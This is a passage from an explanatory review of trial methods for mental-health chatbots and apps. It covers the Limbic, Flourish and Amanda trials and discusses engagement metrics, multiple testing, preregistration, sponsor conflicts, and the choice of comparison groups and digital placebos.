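| Minutes of use over six weeks | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Times opened in week six | 1.0 | 0.2 |
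| Average fall in GAD-7 (anxiety) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Average fall in PHQ-9 (depression) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Answered the final survey | 83% | 83% |

The app group opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook group opened the workbook, and spent 3.8 times as long using it. About a tenth of the workbook group printed the workbook, and the team could not track use on paper. Even so, depression fell equally in both groups. Anxiety fell slightly more in the workbook group, but that group had started about a point higher, and the difference in the rate of improvement was not statistically significant.

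The result does not exclude a small advantage for the app. If the estimated weekly rates of change held for six weeks, the 95% confidence interval for depression runs from 0.3 points in favour of the workbook to 0.9 points in favour of the app. Dropout is unlikely to have hidden much more. With 17% missing from each group, it could have concealed a one-point advantage only if the missing app users did about six points better than the mixed model implies. The team cancelled a planned comparison of the people who completed the trial in each group, because the products themselves might have influenced who dropped out. That is a good reason to make the comparison, since dropout biases the results when the products influence who leaves.

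The reason both groups improved is less clear. The researchers admitted only people with raised symptoms, many of whom would have felt better after six weeks anyway. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the improvement was larger than in the waitlist groups of other trials, but those trials had different participants. This trial had no waitlist group, so it cannot show whether either product worked.

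### Use is a poor stand-in for benefit

McFadyen and colleagues also found that people who spent more time on their product improved faster in both groups. Within the app group, anxiety fell more among those who completed more guided sessions. But people chose how much to do, and those who did more may have been more motivated or already recovering. People randomly assigned the more engaging product used it for nearly four times as many minutes, but their symptoms fell no further than the other group's. The trial doesn't show whether more use of the same product would help, because the app changed the kind of activity as well as the amount, and an hour over six weeks is a small dose.

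The wider evidence shows a similarly weak link between use and improvement. Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2025), in *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*, reviewed 28 trials of apps for depression and anxiety. Of the 89 associations these trials tested between a measure of use and a symptom, 16 were statistically significant, and all 16 linked more use with more improvement. The average correlation across the 13 trials with enough data was 0.16, which means that variation in use was associated with under 3% of the variation in improvement (0.16 squared). When the team counted seven further trials with unreported, non-significant results as zero, the correlation fell to 0.11.

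As the reviewers acknowledge, even this weak correlation may arise because improvement leads to more use, since people who feel an app is helping them have a reason to keep opening it. The same doubt applies to some impressive figures for chatbots. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* cites a study in which people who used Wysa at least twice a week improved by more than five PHQ-9 points. Nobody had assigned them to use it that often. To find out whether more use causes more improvement, researchers would have to assign different amounts of use at random.

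### What paid participants can show

The Limbic trial kept 83% of its participants, partly because the team paid them. They came from Prolific, an online panel whose members take part in research for money. They earned £9 an hour for answering surveys, plus £3 for completing all six, but nothing for using the app or workbook. In the last week, 83% of the workbook group answered the survey, although the group opened the workbook an average of only 0.2 times per person that week.

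A high response rate on a paid panel helps researchers measure symptoms, because they still have scores from people who lost interest. But it doesn't show that people would use the product unprompted. Even the recorded use may be higher than unprompted use would be, since every weekly survey reminded participants that the product existed. In *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, researchers who tested a stress-management chatbot on themselves found that their use fell sharply once its scheduled reminders stopped. On the other hand, panel members had not sought help, and someone who seeks out a chatbot during a bad week may use it more than they did.

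Records from ordinary customers avoid the reminders but have their own distortions. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) analysed 59,602 sessions by 5,082 paying users of Mental, an app marketed mainly to men. It reports that users came back after 92.6% of sessions, although 30.6% of users had only one session. Someone with 100 sessions adds 99 returns to the count, while someone who tries the app once adds none, so the quarter of users with ten or more sessions dominate the figure. The sample also excluded people who had not paid, who probably had less reason to persist.

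### When heavy use is a bad sign

People already open general-purpose chatbots for other purposes, so these chatbots do not depend on reminders, but their total use is even harder to interpret. An hour with ChatGPT may include ten minutes about a quarrel and fifty about a spreadsheet, and researchers cannot tell them apart without reading the messages or asking the user. These chatbots also have no course to complete, so nobody can say how much use would be enough.

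Average use can also hide a small group of very heavy users. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026) cites phone records from more than 6,000 young people in the United States. The median user spent less than a minute a day on generative AI apps, while a small subset spent more than 40 minutes. Birk and colleagues ask whether heavier use predicts better outcomes or reflects greater need, and point to cases of compulsive use and emotional attachment to a chatbot.

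Distress may make people use apps less but chatbots more. In the remote trial where most people never downloaded their app, those who started with worse depression or anxiety used the apps less, perhaps because the exercises took effort. Talking to a chatbot takes little effort, and a person who is too worried to sleep can do it all night. If that person falls into the cycle of reassurance-seeking that Zhai describes, a trial will record long and frequent sessions while the anxiety gets worse.

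Customers of Mental came back after about 88% of the sessions they had given the lowest rating, although heavy users strongly influence this figure. McAlister and colleagues suggest that people may return because they need support and have few alternatives, and that returning often could reflect overreliance. They had no measure of symptoms over time, so they could not tell dependence from useful support.

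Falling use is just as ambiguous. Only one of the researchers who tested the stress chatbot on themselves kept doing its exercises after the reminders stopped, and she no longer needed the chatbot to do them. Her usage records would look much like those of someone who had given up.

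## Why must outcomes and analyses be fixed in advance?

Heavy use of a chatbot can mean either engagement or dependence, so researchers who interpret it after seeing the symptom scores can choose the reading that suits them. They can also choose which questionnaire to treat as the main one, when to measure and whom to exclude. Each choice may be reasonable in itself, but when researchers make these choices after seeing the data, a useless chatbot can easily appear to work, even if nobody means to mislead.

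### How extra tests produce false results

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A trial of a useless chatbot with a single outcome therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. Suppose the team instead tests ten independent outcomes. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

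1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

Half of all false positives would make the chatbot look harmful. The chance of at least one that makes it look helpful is 22%.

Real outcomes are correlated. Lonely people, for example, also tend to be low in mood. If every pair of the ten outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive would fall from 40% to about 29%.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.005, and the overall chance of a false positive returns to about 5%. The trial then needs about 1.7 times as many participants for the same power. It needs fewer if it names one primary outcome and treats the rest as secondary.

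Neither remedy works if researchers can change the plan without readers knowing. Suppose a team plans to judge its chatbot by PHQ-9 scores, finds no difference, notices that loneliness improved and writes a paper about loneliness. Readers will think the team ran one test with a 5% false-positive rate, when it picked the best result from several tests.

Changing the time point has the same effect. If a team measures one outcome at weeks two, four and six and reports whichever week looks best, the chance of a false positive is about one in eight, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the weeks. Changing the exclusions adds less. If the team analyses everyone, repeats the analysis without an arbitrary fifth of the participants, and reports the better result, the chance rises from 5% to about 7%. If the excluded people fared worse than the others, for example because they gave up on the chatbot,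 excluding them also biases the result, as dropout does. Together, three outcomes, three time points and two exclusion rules give 18 possible analyses.

### What registration, preregistration and an analysis plan prevent

Researchers register a trial by filing an entry in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, listing the participants, the comparison group, the main outcomes and the start date. The entry makes a disappointing trial harder to hide, because reviewers can see that it took place and look for the results. It protects against researchers changing the main outcomes to suit the results only if they file it before they see any results.

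Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before seeing the data, either in a trial registry or on a general research website. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan and see whether the researchers added or dropped a primary outcome.

A brief plan can leave many choices open. Suppose a team preregisters a test of "depression after the programme among people who used the chatbot". It could measure depression with the PHQ-9 or another scale, after four weeks or eight, and as a final score or a change from the start. It could count as users everyone who opened the chatbot at least once, or only those who opened it every week. These choices allow 16 analyses, all consistent with the plan. Researchers can remove this freedom with a full statistical analysis plan, which specifies the scale, the measurement date, the statistical model, who counts in each group,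 how they will handle missing scores and how they will correct for multiple tests.

Researchers can still explore their data, provided they label what they find as exploratory. An unplanned finding that loneliness decreased, for example, is a good reason to make loneliness the primary outcome of the next trial.

### How often researchers depart from this

Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues (2018), in *Nonpublication Rates and Characteristics of Registered Randomized Clinical Trials in Digital Health*, followed 556 trials that were due to finish between 2010 and 2013. Researchers had registered only 29.3% of them before the trial began. Five years after completion, 27% remained unpublished, compared with 17.9% of the 78 trials on mental health and neurological conditions. Most of the 556 trials tested websites and only 14 tested phone apps, so few resemble today's app trials.

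The true share of unpublished trials is probably higher than 27%. Some researchers register late because a journal requires it, and by then they already have a paper to publish. Among trials registered in advance, 35% remained unpublished, compared with 23.7% of those registered later. The figures also exclude trials that were never registered.

Al-Durra and colleagues checked whether a publication reported at least one of the registered primary outcomes, but did not measure how often researchers changed an outcome. For medicine in general, *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 389 trials with a clear primary outcome registered in advance. In 130 of them (33.4%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Most often, in 66 trials, researchers omitted the registered outcome or no longer labeled it as primary. Forty papers introduced a new primary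 outcome, and 17 changed the time of measurement. The share in app trials could be higher or lower.

Registration practice varies widely. *Reporting of Positive Results in Randomized Controlled Trials* found that only one of 63 trials published in four leading behavioural health journals in 2008 and 2009 was adequately registered. By contrast, *Efficacy of Digital Health Interventions for Insomnia*, a review of 44 trials, rated 29 as having a low risk of selective reporting. Most of the other 15 had missing or incomplete registrations.

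### The Flourish trial

Flourish is a student wellbeing app built around a chatbot called Sunnie. Users record how they feel, talk with Sunnie and receive suggestions such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the app in autumn 2024 on 486 undergraduates at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College, a community college in California.

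Survey software randomly assigned the students to use the app at least two days a week for six weeks or to join a waitlist and keep their usual access to campus support. Everyone received course or research credit for answering surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks. At week six, 70% to 74% of each group answered. The researchers used mixed models and an intention-to-treat analysis.

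The paper groups its main measures under emotional, social and overall wellbeing. The table shows the change in each group's published average from baseline to week six, and gives the difference in baseline standard deviations. The p-values come from the team's models.

| Outcome (range) | Waitlist | App | Difference in favour of app (SD) | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive feelings (0 to 36) | −1.27 | +0.45 | 0.26 | 0.020 |
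| Negative feelings (0 to 36) | −0.50 | −0.55 | 0.01 | 0.933 |
| Loneliness (3 to 9) | −0.20 | −0.48 | 0.17 | 0.040 |
| Belonging on campus (0 to 10) | +0.07 | +0.47 | 0.19 | 0.032 |
| Closeness to the university (1 to 7) | +0.07 | +0.27 | 0.14 | 0.072 |
| Resilience (6 to 30) | −0.31 | +0.64 | 0.21 | 0.036 |
| Mindfulness (0 to 30) | −1.74 | −0.24 | 0.25 | 0.037 |
| Flourishing (8 to 56) | −0.63 | +0.33 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

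The benefits are small, and some reflect decline in the waitlist group more than improvement in the app group. For positive feelings, most of the gap arose because the waitlist group's score fell during the term. The team found no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work, which it attributes to the students' mild symptoms, the short trial and the app's focus on prevention.

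With eight tests of a useless app, chance would produce 0.4 significant results on average. The trial found six, which would be very unlikely by chance even if the outcomes had a correlation of 0.5. Yet all six p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.04, so none would pass a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, which requires a value below about 0.006. The trial therefore gives reasonable evidence that the app group answered more positively overall, but weak evidence for any particular benefit, such as less loneliness. The main text names no single primary outcome and mentions a correction for multiple tests only in a separate analysis of who benefited most. The abstract includes closeness to the community among the significant improvements, although its p-value was 0.072.

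The researchers preregistered their hypotheses on AsPredicted, a website for registering study plans. Readers can compare the plan with the paper to check whether the team expected these benefits and had always considered depression and anxiety additional measures. Preregistration can't show why the app group answered more positively. Those students knew they had been given an app, and some may have answered more cheerfully for that reason. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that, without an active control, they cannot separate the effects of the app's content from such general effects.

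### When the maker runs the trial

Two of the six researchers, Cachia and Zhao, are employees and directors of Flourish Science, which makes the app. A third, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declare no conflicts of interest. The team published its data and analysis code, so outsiders can rerun the analysis and apply their own corrections.

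A company can influence a trial while still following its preregistered plan. It can compare its product with a waitlist instead of a more demanding alternative, choose outcomes on which the product is likely to do well, or decline to publish a disappointing result. In Al-Durra and colleagues' data, 39.5% of company-led trials remained unpublished, compared with 26.1% of the others, but with only 38 company-led trials, the difference could be due to chance.

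Makers do publish unflattering results. Limbic's trial found that its app reduced symptoms no more than a digital workbook. A conflict of interest is a reason to examine the design closely and to want an independent replication, but it doesn't show that a result is wrong. A company could reduce the concern by giving an outside team control of the analysis and agreeing in advance to let it publish whatever it finds.

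Flourish Science has since registered a larger trial that aims to enroll 2,500 students at 11 universities and colleges in three countries. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study of Student Flourishing*, it compares the app alone, the app used with a friend, and existing campus resources plus information about a national mental health charity. The registry entry, as Syfrah (2025) reproduces it, lists ten primary outcomes, including positive and negative feelings, loneliness and resilience. Depression and anxiety are among the secondary outcomes. Unless the analysis plan corrects for multiple testing or ranks the ten primary outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% if the outcomes are uncorrelated, or about 29% if their correlation is 0.5.

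The entry also lists 22 September 2025 as the start date, but the company submitted the entry to the registry on 21 November. By then the first students could have finished their six weeks, so the entry alone cannot show that the company chose the outcomes before it had any data. An earlier plan on another website would remove that concern.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Longitudinal Well-Being Study* describes another registered Flourish trial, which is listed as "not yet enrolling". It would have 200 participants and an active control group that would read mental health material each week and reflect on it. If the company runs this trial, reviewers can use the entry to check whether the results of this more demanding comparison are published.

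### What the reporting guidelines cover

Four guidelines are relevant to what researchers must disclose about a chatbot trial. They cover only reporting, so a badly designed trial can comply fully. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the general guideline and has 30 items. Many journals endorse CONSORT. *CONSORT-EHEALTH* (Eysenbach, 2011) added items for websites and apps. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), known as CONSORT-AI, added 14 items for AI. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents the CHART statement, the newest of the four.

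| Guideline | Intended for | What researchers must or should report | Fit with a trial of a chatbot's effect on users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CONSORT 2025 | All randomised trials | Registration date; where to find the protocol and analysis plan; the exact measure and time point of each outcome; later changes and the reasons; authors' conflicts of interest | Full, but with no items specific to software |
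| CONSORT-EHEALTH | Trials of websites and apps | The version, and whether its content stayed frozen; how they measured use and dropout; whether any author owns or developed the product | Good |
| CONSORT-AI | Trials of AI in health care | The version, and whether it changed during the trial; inputs and outputs; how they looked for errors | Partial |
| CHART | Studies that score chatbots' answers to health questions | The model and its date; the prompts; what counts as a good answer; who judged the answers, and whether they knew which chatbot wrote them | Only for scoring conversations |

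CONSORT-AI is an imperfect fit for supportive chatbots because its examples are mostly systems that help clinicians, such as software that reads scans. A scan can be too blurred to use, and researchers can check a diagnosis against a later test. In a supportive conversation, the input is whatever the user wants to say, and an error may be a reply that encourages a harmful plan. Liu and colleagues also left out systems that keep learning from new data, because in 2020 they knew of no concrete examples in health care.

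CHART suits studies that send standard questions to a chatbot and rate the replies. Huo and colleagues exclude randomised trials and studies that follow patients over time. They plan versions for other designs and, until then, recommend combining CHART with the appropriate guideline, such as CONSORT. Rating a chatbot's replies does not show whether it improves its users' wellbeing, and *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which follows CHART, warns that its ratings are not evidence of patient outcomes.

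A chatbot trial should therefore follow CONSORT 2025 and add the items on versions, use and errors from the other three. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials and found that the typical trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items, but the algorithm version was among the items most often missing.

### What a chatbot trial has to fix that an app trial does not

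Researchers can specify an unguided app by archiving one version of it, but a chatbot's replies depend on settings that the user may never see. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* warns that the same product name may refer to different underlying models over time. A team should fix the model and at least four other things before it recruits anyone.

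The **system prompt** is the set of hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. The same model may listen and ask questions under one prompt, and offer exercises or urge the user to call a friend under another. Flourish ran on two OpenAI models and several dozen prompts and workflows, so no one could recreate Sunnie from the model names alone. A company that regards its prompts as trade secrets could deposit them under seal with an independent party until the trial ends.

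Some chatbots carry information from one conversation to the next. With memory on, a chatbot can refer in week six to what a participant told it in the previous five weeks, so each participant uses a slightly different product. The plan should specify whether memory is on, whether participants start with a new account, and whether they may delete what the chatbot has stored.

People can talk to a general-purpose chatbot about anything, so researchers need to decide before the trial whether to restrict the topics and, if not, which conversations count as emotional support. If they decide afterwards, they can select the conversations associated with improvement. They should also specify in advance which requests the chatbot will refuse and what happens when someone mentions suicide.

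A team with thousands of transcripts may use a second language model to score them, for instance for warmth or excessive agreement with the user. The grader's model, instructions and scale are then part of the outcome measure, so a team that tries five versions of the instructions effectively has five outcomes. If the five scores were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 23%. Similar instructions would produce overlapping scores and a lower chance. The plan should include the exact instructions, the sample of transcripts and a comparison with human raters who do not know which group each transcript comes from.

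### Can a fixed plan suit a product that keeps changing?

Developers may object that a plan written in January will describe an obsolete chatbot by June. They may also want to drop a version that performs badly instead of giving it to people for another three months.

Much of what a trial plan fixes does not depend on the product. A company can improve its chatbot every week while the researchers still compare PHQ-9 scores at week eight among everyone they randomised. The result then applies to the chatbot as it changed over those weeks, which may be what a buyer wants to know, provided the team records each update.

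In an adaptive design, researchers can also change the trial itself while it is running, according to rules they set beforehand. Hopewell and colleagues point to a separate CONSORT extension for such trials. A team might start with two system prompts and a control group, compare the results halfway through, and drop the prompt with the worse average. Before the trial, it would register the date of that comparison, the rule for dropping a prompt and the adjustment to the final analysis.

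The adjustment matters because each look at the data is another chance for a false positive. If a team tests a chatbot against a control group halfway through the trial and again at the end, and would claim success at the 5% level either time, the overall chance of a false positive is about 8%. A threshold of 2.9% at each look brings it back to 5%. If the team registers the rule in advance, it can stop early for a good reason and readers can still trust the error rate.

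Researchers may have to change their plan during a trial, for example because a provider withdraws a model or a safety problem forces a new system prompt. Under CONSORT 2025, they can make such changes if they report and explain them. A change is easier to trust if the team made it before anyone had compared the groups' results, and a dated amendment to the registration lets readers check when it was made.

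## What should the comparison group receive?

A registered plan stops researchers from switching to an easier comparison once they see the results, but they can still choose an easy one at the start.

### What each comparison rules out

People who use a chatbot for a month may feel better for several reasons. They might have recovered without it. People who expect a product to help often feel better, or at least report that they do. Setting aside time and getting a response may help, whatever the conversation is about. The content, such as good advice or a useful exercise, may also help.

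Suppose PHQ-9 scores in a chatbot group fall by five points: 2.5 from natural recovery, 1 from expectation, 0.5 from time and attention, and 1 from the content of the conversations. The table shows the result a trial would produce with each of four comparison groups if these contributions simply add up and the standard deviation is 5. An assessment-only group only answers the questionnaires. A digital placebo is a placebo app or chatbot.

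| Comparison group | What it rules out | Its own improvement | Chatbot's apparent benefit | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waitlist | Natural recovery, but imperfectly | 2.0 | 3.0 (d = 0.6) | 44 |
| Assessment only, with no product promised | Natural recovery | 2.5 | 2.5 (d = 0.5) | 64 |
| Active control, such as a journal | Natural recovery, attention and some expectation | 3.5 | 1.5 (d = 0.3) | 178 |
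| Convincing digital placebo | All of these, including expectation | 4.0 | 1.0 (d = 0.2) | 400 |

The example assumes that waiting for a promised product slows recovery by half a point, and that people expect half as much from a journal as from a chatbot. If journaling itself helps, the chatbot's advantage over it shrinks further. All four results are correct, but they answer different questions. A small company has two reasons to choose a waitlist, since that comparison makes the chatbot look best and needs the fewest participants.

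Real trials use a wider range of comparisons. App trials use 11 types, which form five tiers from least to most demanding.

| Tier | Types of comparison | Example in a chatbot trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (weakest) | No treatment | A waitlist |
| 4 | A minimal placebo; minimal usual care for both groups | An app that shows only a timer; a list of local therapists |
| 3 | A placebo that takes as much time and raises similar hopes; substantial usual care for both groups; a weaker digital product | A chatbot that avoids personal problems; antidepressants for everyone; a mood diary app |
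| 2 | A non-digital activity that is meant to help but is not a leading treatment | A peer support group |
| 1 (strongest) | A leading non-digital treatment; a comparable digital product; the same product with an ingredient removed; the basic product, when the tested version has an ingredient added | Therapy with a psychologist; an established therapy app; the chatbot without its exercises; the chatbot without its new memory feature |

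A higher-tier comparison group isn't always better. Comparing a chatbot with the same chatbot minus its exercises is a strong test of the exercises, but it can't show whether the chatbot as a whole is worth using. An early trial can reasonably start with a weak comparison, because a product that works no better than doing nothing needs no further testing.

### Why a waitlist may hold people back

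People on a waitlist know that help is coming, and this may change what they do in the meantime. *The Other Side of the Coin*, an article on how psychotherapy can do harm, describes how they may expect to stay unwell until treatment starts and may give up their own ways of coping. Someone who would otherwise have called a friend or gone back to running may wait for the app instead.

The best evidence on this question comes from therapy with human support. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, analysed 333 trials with 41,480 participants. The average effect size was 0.95 against waitlists and 0.63 against usual care. The treated groups improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, but people on waitlists improved by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for people in usual care. On a PHQ-9 with a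 standard deviation of 5, that is 1.9 and 3.2 points. The difference in effect sizes remained after the team adjusted for features such as therapy type and recruitment method.

These figures don't show how much harm waiting does, because usual care may include antidepressants or counselling, which probably account for some of the 1.3-point gap. A better test would compare people who expect the treatment later with people who know they won't get it. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* draws this distinction and warns that symptoms may persist because people are waiting for treatment. An earlier analysis of face-to-face therapy found that people on waitlists did worse than those who expected no treatment, and its authors called the waitlist a "nocebo", a harmful counterpart of the placebo.

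In *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023) examined 11,803 people in the control groups of 107 trials of digital programmes for depression. Waitlisted people improved by 0.29 standard deviations between 9 and 24 weeks after the start, which the team regards as a refutation of the nocebo view. But waiting could slow a recovery without stopping it. If the same people would have improved by 0.5 with no promise of treatment, waiting would have reduced their improvement by about 0.2. Some improvement is normal in any case. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an estimate that 35% of the improvement in treated depression is spontaneous.

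Researchers could avoid the problem by telling the comparison group that it won't get the product. More participants would probably drop out without the promise of the product, but researchers could pay them to answer the surveys. Waiting can also be the realistic alternative to using a chatbot. If a health service has a six-month queue for therapy, a trial can leave everyone in the queue and give half of them a chatbot. The difference in outcomes between the two groups then shows what the chatbot adds.

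### Can a placebo app equalise expectations?

People may expect less of an active control than of a new AI product. Drug researchers deal with this by giving everyone pills that look identical. A digital placebo has to be as convincing as the real product without containing anything that helps.

In *Induction of Efficacy Expectancies in an Ambulatory Smartphone-Based Digital Placebo* (2021), Stalujanis, Neufeld and colleagues tested whether researchers can control what people expect from a useless app. For 20 days, 132 healthy participants, mostly psychology students in Basel, watched two-minute videos. The videos alternated daily between plain green and a "sound" that participants were told was too soft to hear.

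The team randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group read at the start that green light and soft tones affect brain regions involved in unpleasant emotions. A second group took selfies before and after some of the videos, and the app then showed them a fake analysis in which their mood and stress had improved. A third group got both the explanation and the false feedback. The control group got neither and believed that the study only tracked mood and stress.

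Confidence in the app fell in every group. The median credibility rating across all participants dropped from 16 to 9, and the median rating of expected benefit dropped from 11 to 7. Both ratings fell least in the group that got both messages and in the group that got neither. At the end, the students who heard no claims had the highest median expectation of benefit, 8.5, compared with 6 among those who received only the false feedback.

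Persuasive instructions therefore don't guarantee that two groups will have equal expectations. Stalujanis and colleagues attribute some of the decline in expectations to the programme being long and monotonous. A dull placebo may start out as credible as a lively chatbot but become less credible within a week, so researchers need to ask about expectations throughout a trial. The paper reports expectations but not mood, so it can't show how much expecting to benefit improves a user's mood.

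Other placebos have failed because they seemed to help. *Placebos and ethics in digital therapeutics* (Lutz and Ayearst, 2026) describes a trial of a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The control group played a word game, and the researchers told families that the trial compared two experimental treatments. The video game did better on the main test of attention but not on everyday symptoms. The word game may also have helped, because regular, focused play without distractions may be good for children with ADHD. Or neither game may have affected everyday symptoms much.

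In a trial of an app for schizophrenia, the placebo was little more than a timer. Afterwards, 78% of the people with the real app guessed correctly which one they had, compared with 38% of those with the timer. If everyone had to choose, 62% of the timer group believed they had the real app, 16 percentage points fewer than in the treatment group. That difference can bias the comparison. If believing they had the real app lowered people's symptom scores by two points, it would create a false benefit of about 0.3 points. The guesses may also reflect the results, since people who feel better may conclude that they had the real app. Some participants found the timer useful because it drew their attention away from hallucinations or reminded them to practise mindfulness.

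Lutz, Offidani and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, reviewed 14 trials of digital treatments, about half of which used some form of placebo. None reported whether participants had guessed their group. The trials also used the label "placebo" inconsistently. One called general wellbeing content an active treatment, while another used similar content as its placebo.

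Lutz and Ayearst, who have advised companies on digital placebos, argue that low-risk products should not always have to pass this test. Developing a convincing placebo can take months that a small company could spend making its product easier to use. They add that patients care about whether they improve, and that they experience the whole improvement, including any placebo effect.

A patient's improvement while using a chatbot includes natural recovery, which would have happened anyway. It can also include benefits from expectation, which people would not get without some product. If most of a chatbot's benefit comes from expectation, a cheaper and more private product that people believe in could do as well. A health service needs to know whether this is the case before it pays for a chatbot, even if the patient does not care why they improved.

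### What would an inert conversation be?

A placebo pill leaves out the drug, so researchers building a placebo chatbot must decide which part of the chatbot corresponds to the drug. Lutz and colleagues point out that a supportive relationship counts as part of the placebo in a drug trial, whereas in psychotherapy it may be one of the main reasons treatment works. A control group that gets warm, regular support therefore already gets much of what therapy offers.

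If a company claims that its chatbot's cognitive behavioural exercises reduce depression, a friendly chatbot without the exercises is a reasonable placebo. A placebo for ChatGPT, which has no set exercises, is much harder to find. Its users often value being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged. If warmth and attention are the proposed benefit, a warm and attentive placebo includes what researchers want to test.

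Researchers could instead use a neutral bot, which is the same model instructed to give the same information without sympathy. But a person who describes a break-up and gets a flat reply may feel worse. Suppose people improve by three points with a warm chatbot, two with a neutral one, and three with no chatbot. The warm chatbot beats the neutral one by a point but is no better than having no chatbot. Researchers would see this only if the trial included a group with no chatbot.

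No conversation can serve as an inert control for every purpose. Each possible comparison shares some features with a supportive chatbot and lacks others, so the choice of comparison determines which question the trial can answer.

| Comparison | What it shares with a supportive chatbot | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual habits | Only the trial's questionnaires | Are people better off if someone offers them the chatbot? |
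| Journaling | Time spent putting a problem into words | Does getting a reply add anything? |
| Hobby chat with an AI | A friendly, attentive reply | Does discussing a problem help more than a pleasant conversation? |
| Neutral bot | The same subjects and information | Does warmth add anything? |
| Human partner | Warmth, attention and a reply | Is the chatbot as good as a person? |

People's usual habits are the most relevant comparison for a public health body, but they differ from person to person and may already include ChatGPT. If the comparison is a human partner, the result depends on who that partner is, since a chatbot that does as well as a stranger may still do much worse than a close friend or a trained counsellor. Such a trial also has to be large, because showing that a chatbot is at most 0.2 standard deviations worse than a person takes about 400 people per group, even if the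 two are equally good. A trial on loneliness, discussed in a later section, used human peers.

### Chatting or writing: the Amanda trial

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) compared the chatbot Amanda with a writing exercise. Amanda is GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that ChatGPT used at the time, set up to act as a relationship therapist. It was instructed to reflect back what the user wrote, show empathy, ask one question at a time and save suggestions for the end.

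In July 2024 the team used Prolific to recruit people who had a partner and a specific problem in the relationship. It excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts or domestic violence. The analysis covers 258 people, of whom 130 talked to Amanda for 20 to 30 minutes and 128 spent a similar time writing. The writers described a recent conflict, considered how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone would see it, and planned how to take that view in future arguments. Earlier research had found that this exercise helps couples, so it was a demanding comparison.

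The researchers had predicted that Amanda would do better. Both groups improved by similar amounts on 13 of 14 measures, including relationship satisfaction, communication and distress about the problem. Average scores per question on the WHO-5 rose by 0.22 in the Amanda group and 0.18 in the writing group over two weeks. Only one measure changed differently in the two groups. Immediately after the session, people who had talked to Amanda reported less of a pattern in which one partner presses for a discussion and the other withdraws, but the difference was no longer significant two weeks later. With 14 independent tests, chance alone would produce 0.7 significant differences on average.

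Participants liked the chatbot Amanda, rating it 4.19 out of 5 for usability and 4.75 out of 6 for how well they worked with it. People can evidently enjoy talking to a chatbot and still get no more from it than from a writing exercise.

The trial does not establish either of Vowels and colleagues' conclusions, that Amanda is effective and that it is comparable to the exercise. Like the Limbic trial, it had no untreated group, so natural recovery could explain the improvement in both groups. It was also too small to show that the two are equivalent. By the rule of 16/d², groups of about 130 have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35, but a chatbot's advantage over a good writing exercise could easily be 0.1 or 0.2.

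The team also excluded people who didn't finish their task or had technical trouble with the chatbot. Such exclusions tend to make a product look better, which makes it more notable that Amanda did no better than the writing exercise. However, the exclusions could have affected the writing group's results too.

### Advice or hobby chat: the UK trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which compared two kinds of conversation with the same AI. The researchers ran it mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Two of the ten authors worked or had worked at Limbic, which makes Limbic Care.

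In July 2025 the team used Prolific to recruit 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each chose a subject (health, career or relationships) and answered questions about it. Software then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

In eight of the groups, the chatbot discussed a personal problem and gave advice. These groups covered every combination of three choices: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether its advice was specific or general, and whether it could see the person's background and questionnaire answers. In the ninth group, the chatbot talked about the person's hobbies or interests. A separate model checked every reply and replaced any that seemed harmful.

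Participants answered ten questionnaires before the conversation, immediately afterwards and two to three weeks later. These included short versions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, the WHO-5, and measures of sleep, social life and mood. The researchers combined the answers into a single wellbeing score. However, they named wellbeing as an additional outcome, and the primary outcome was whether people reported following the advice.

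The team paid participants at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the second. About 95% completed the follow-up, with no noticeable difference between groups, so dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

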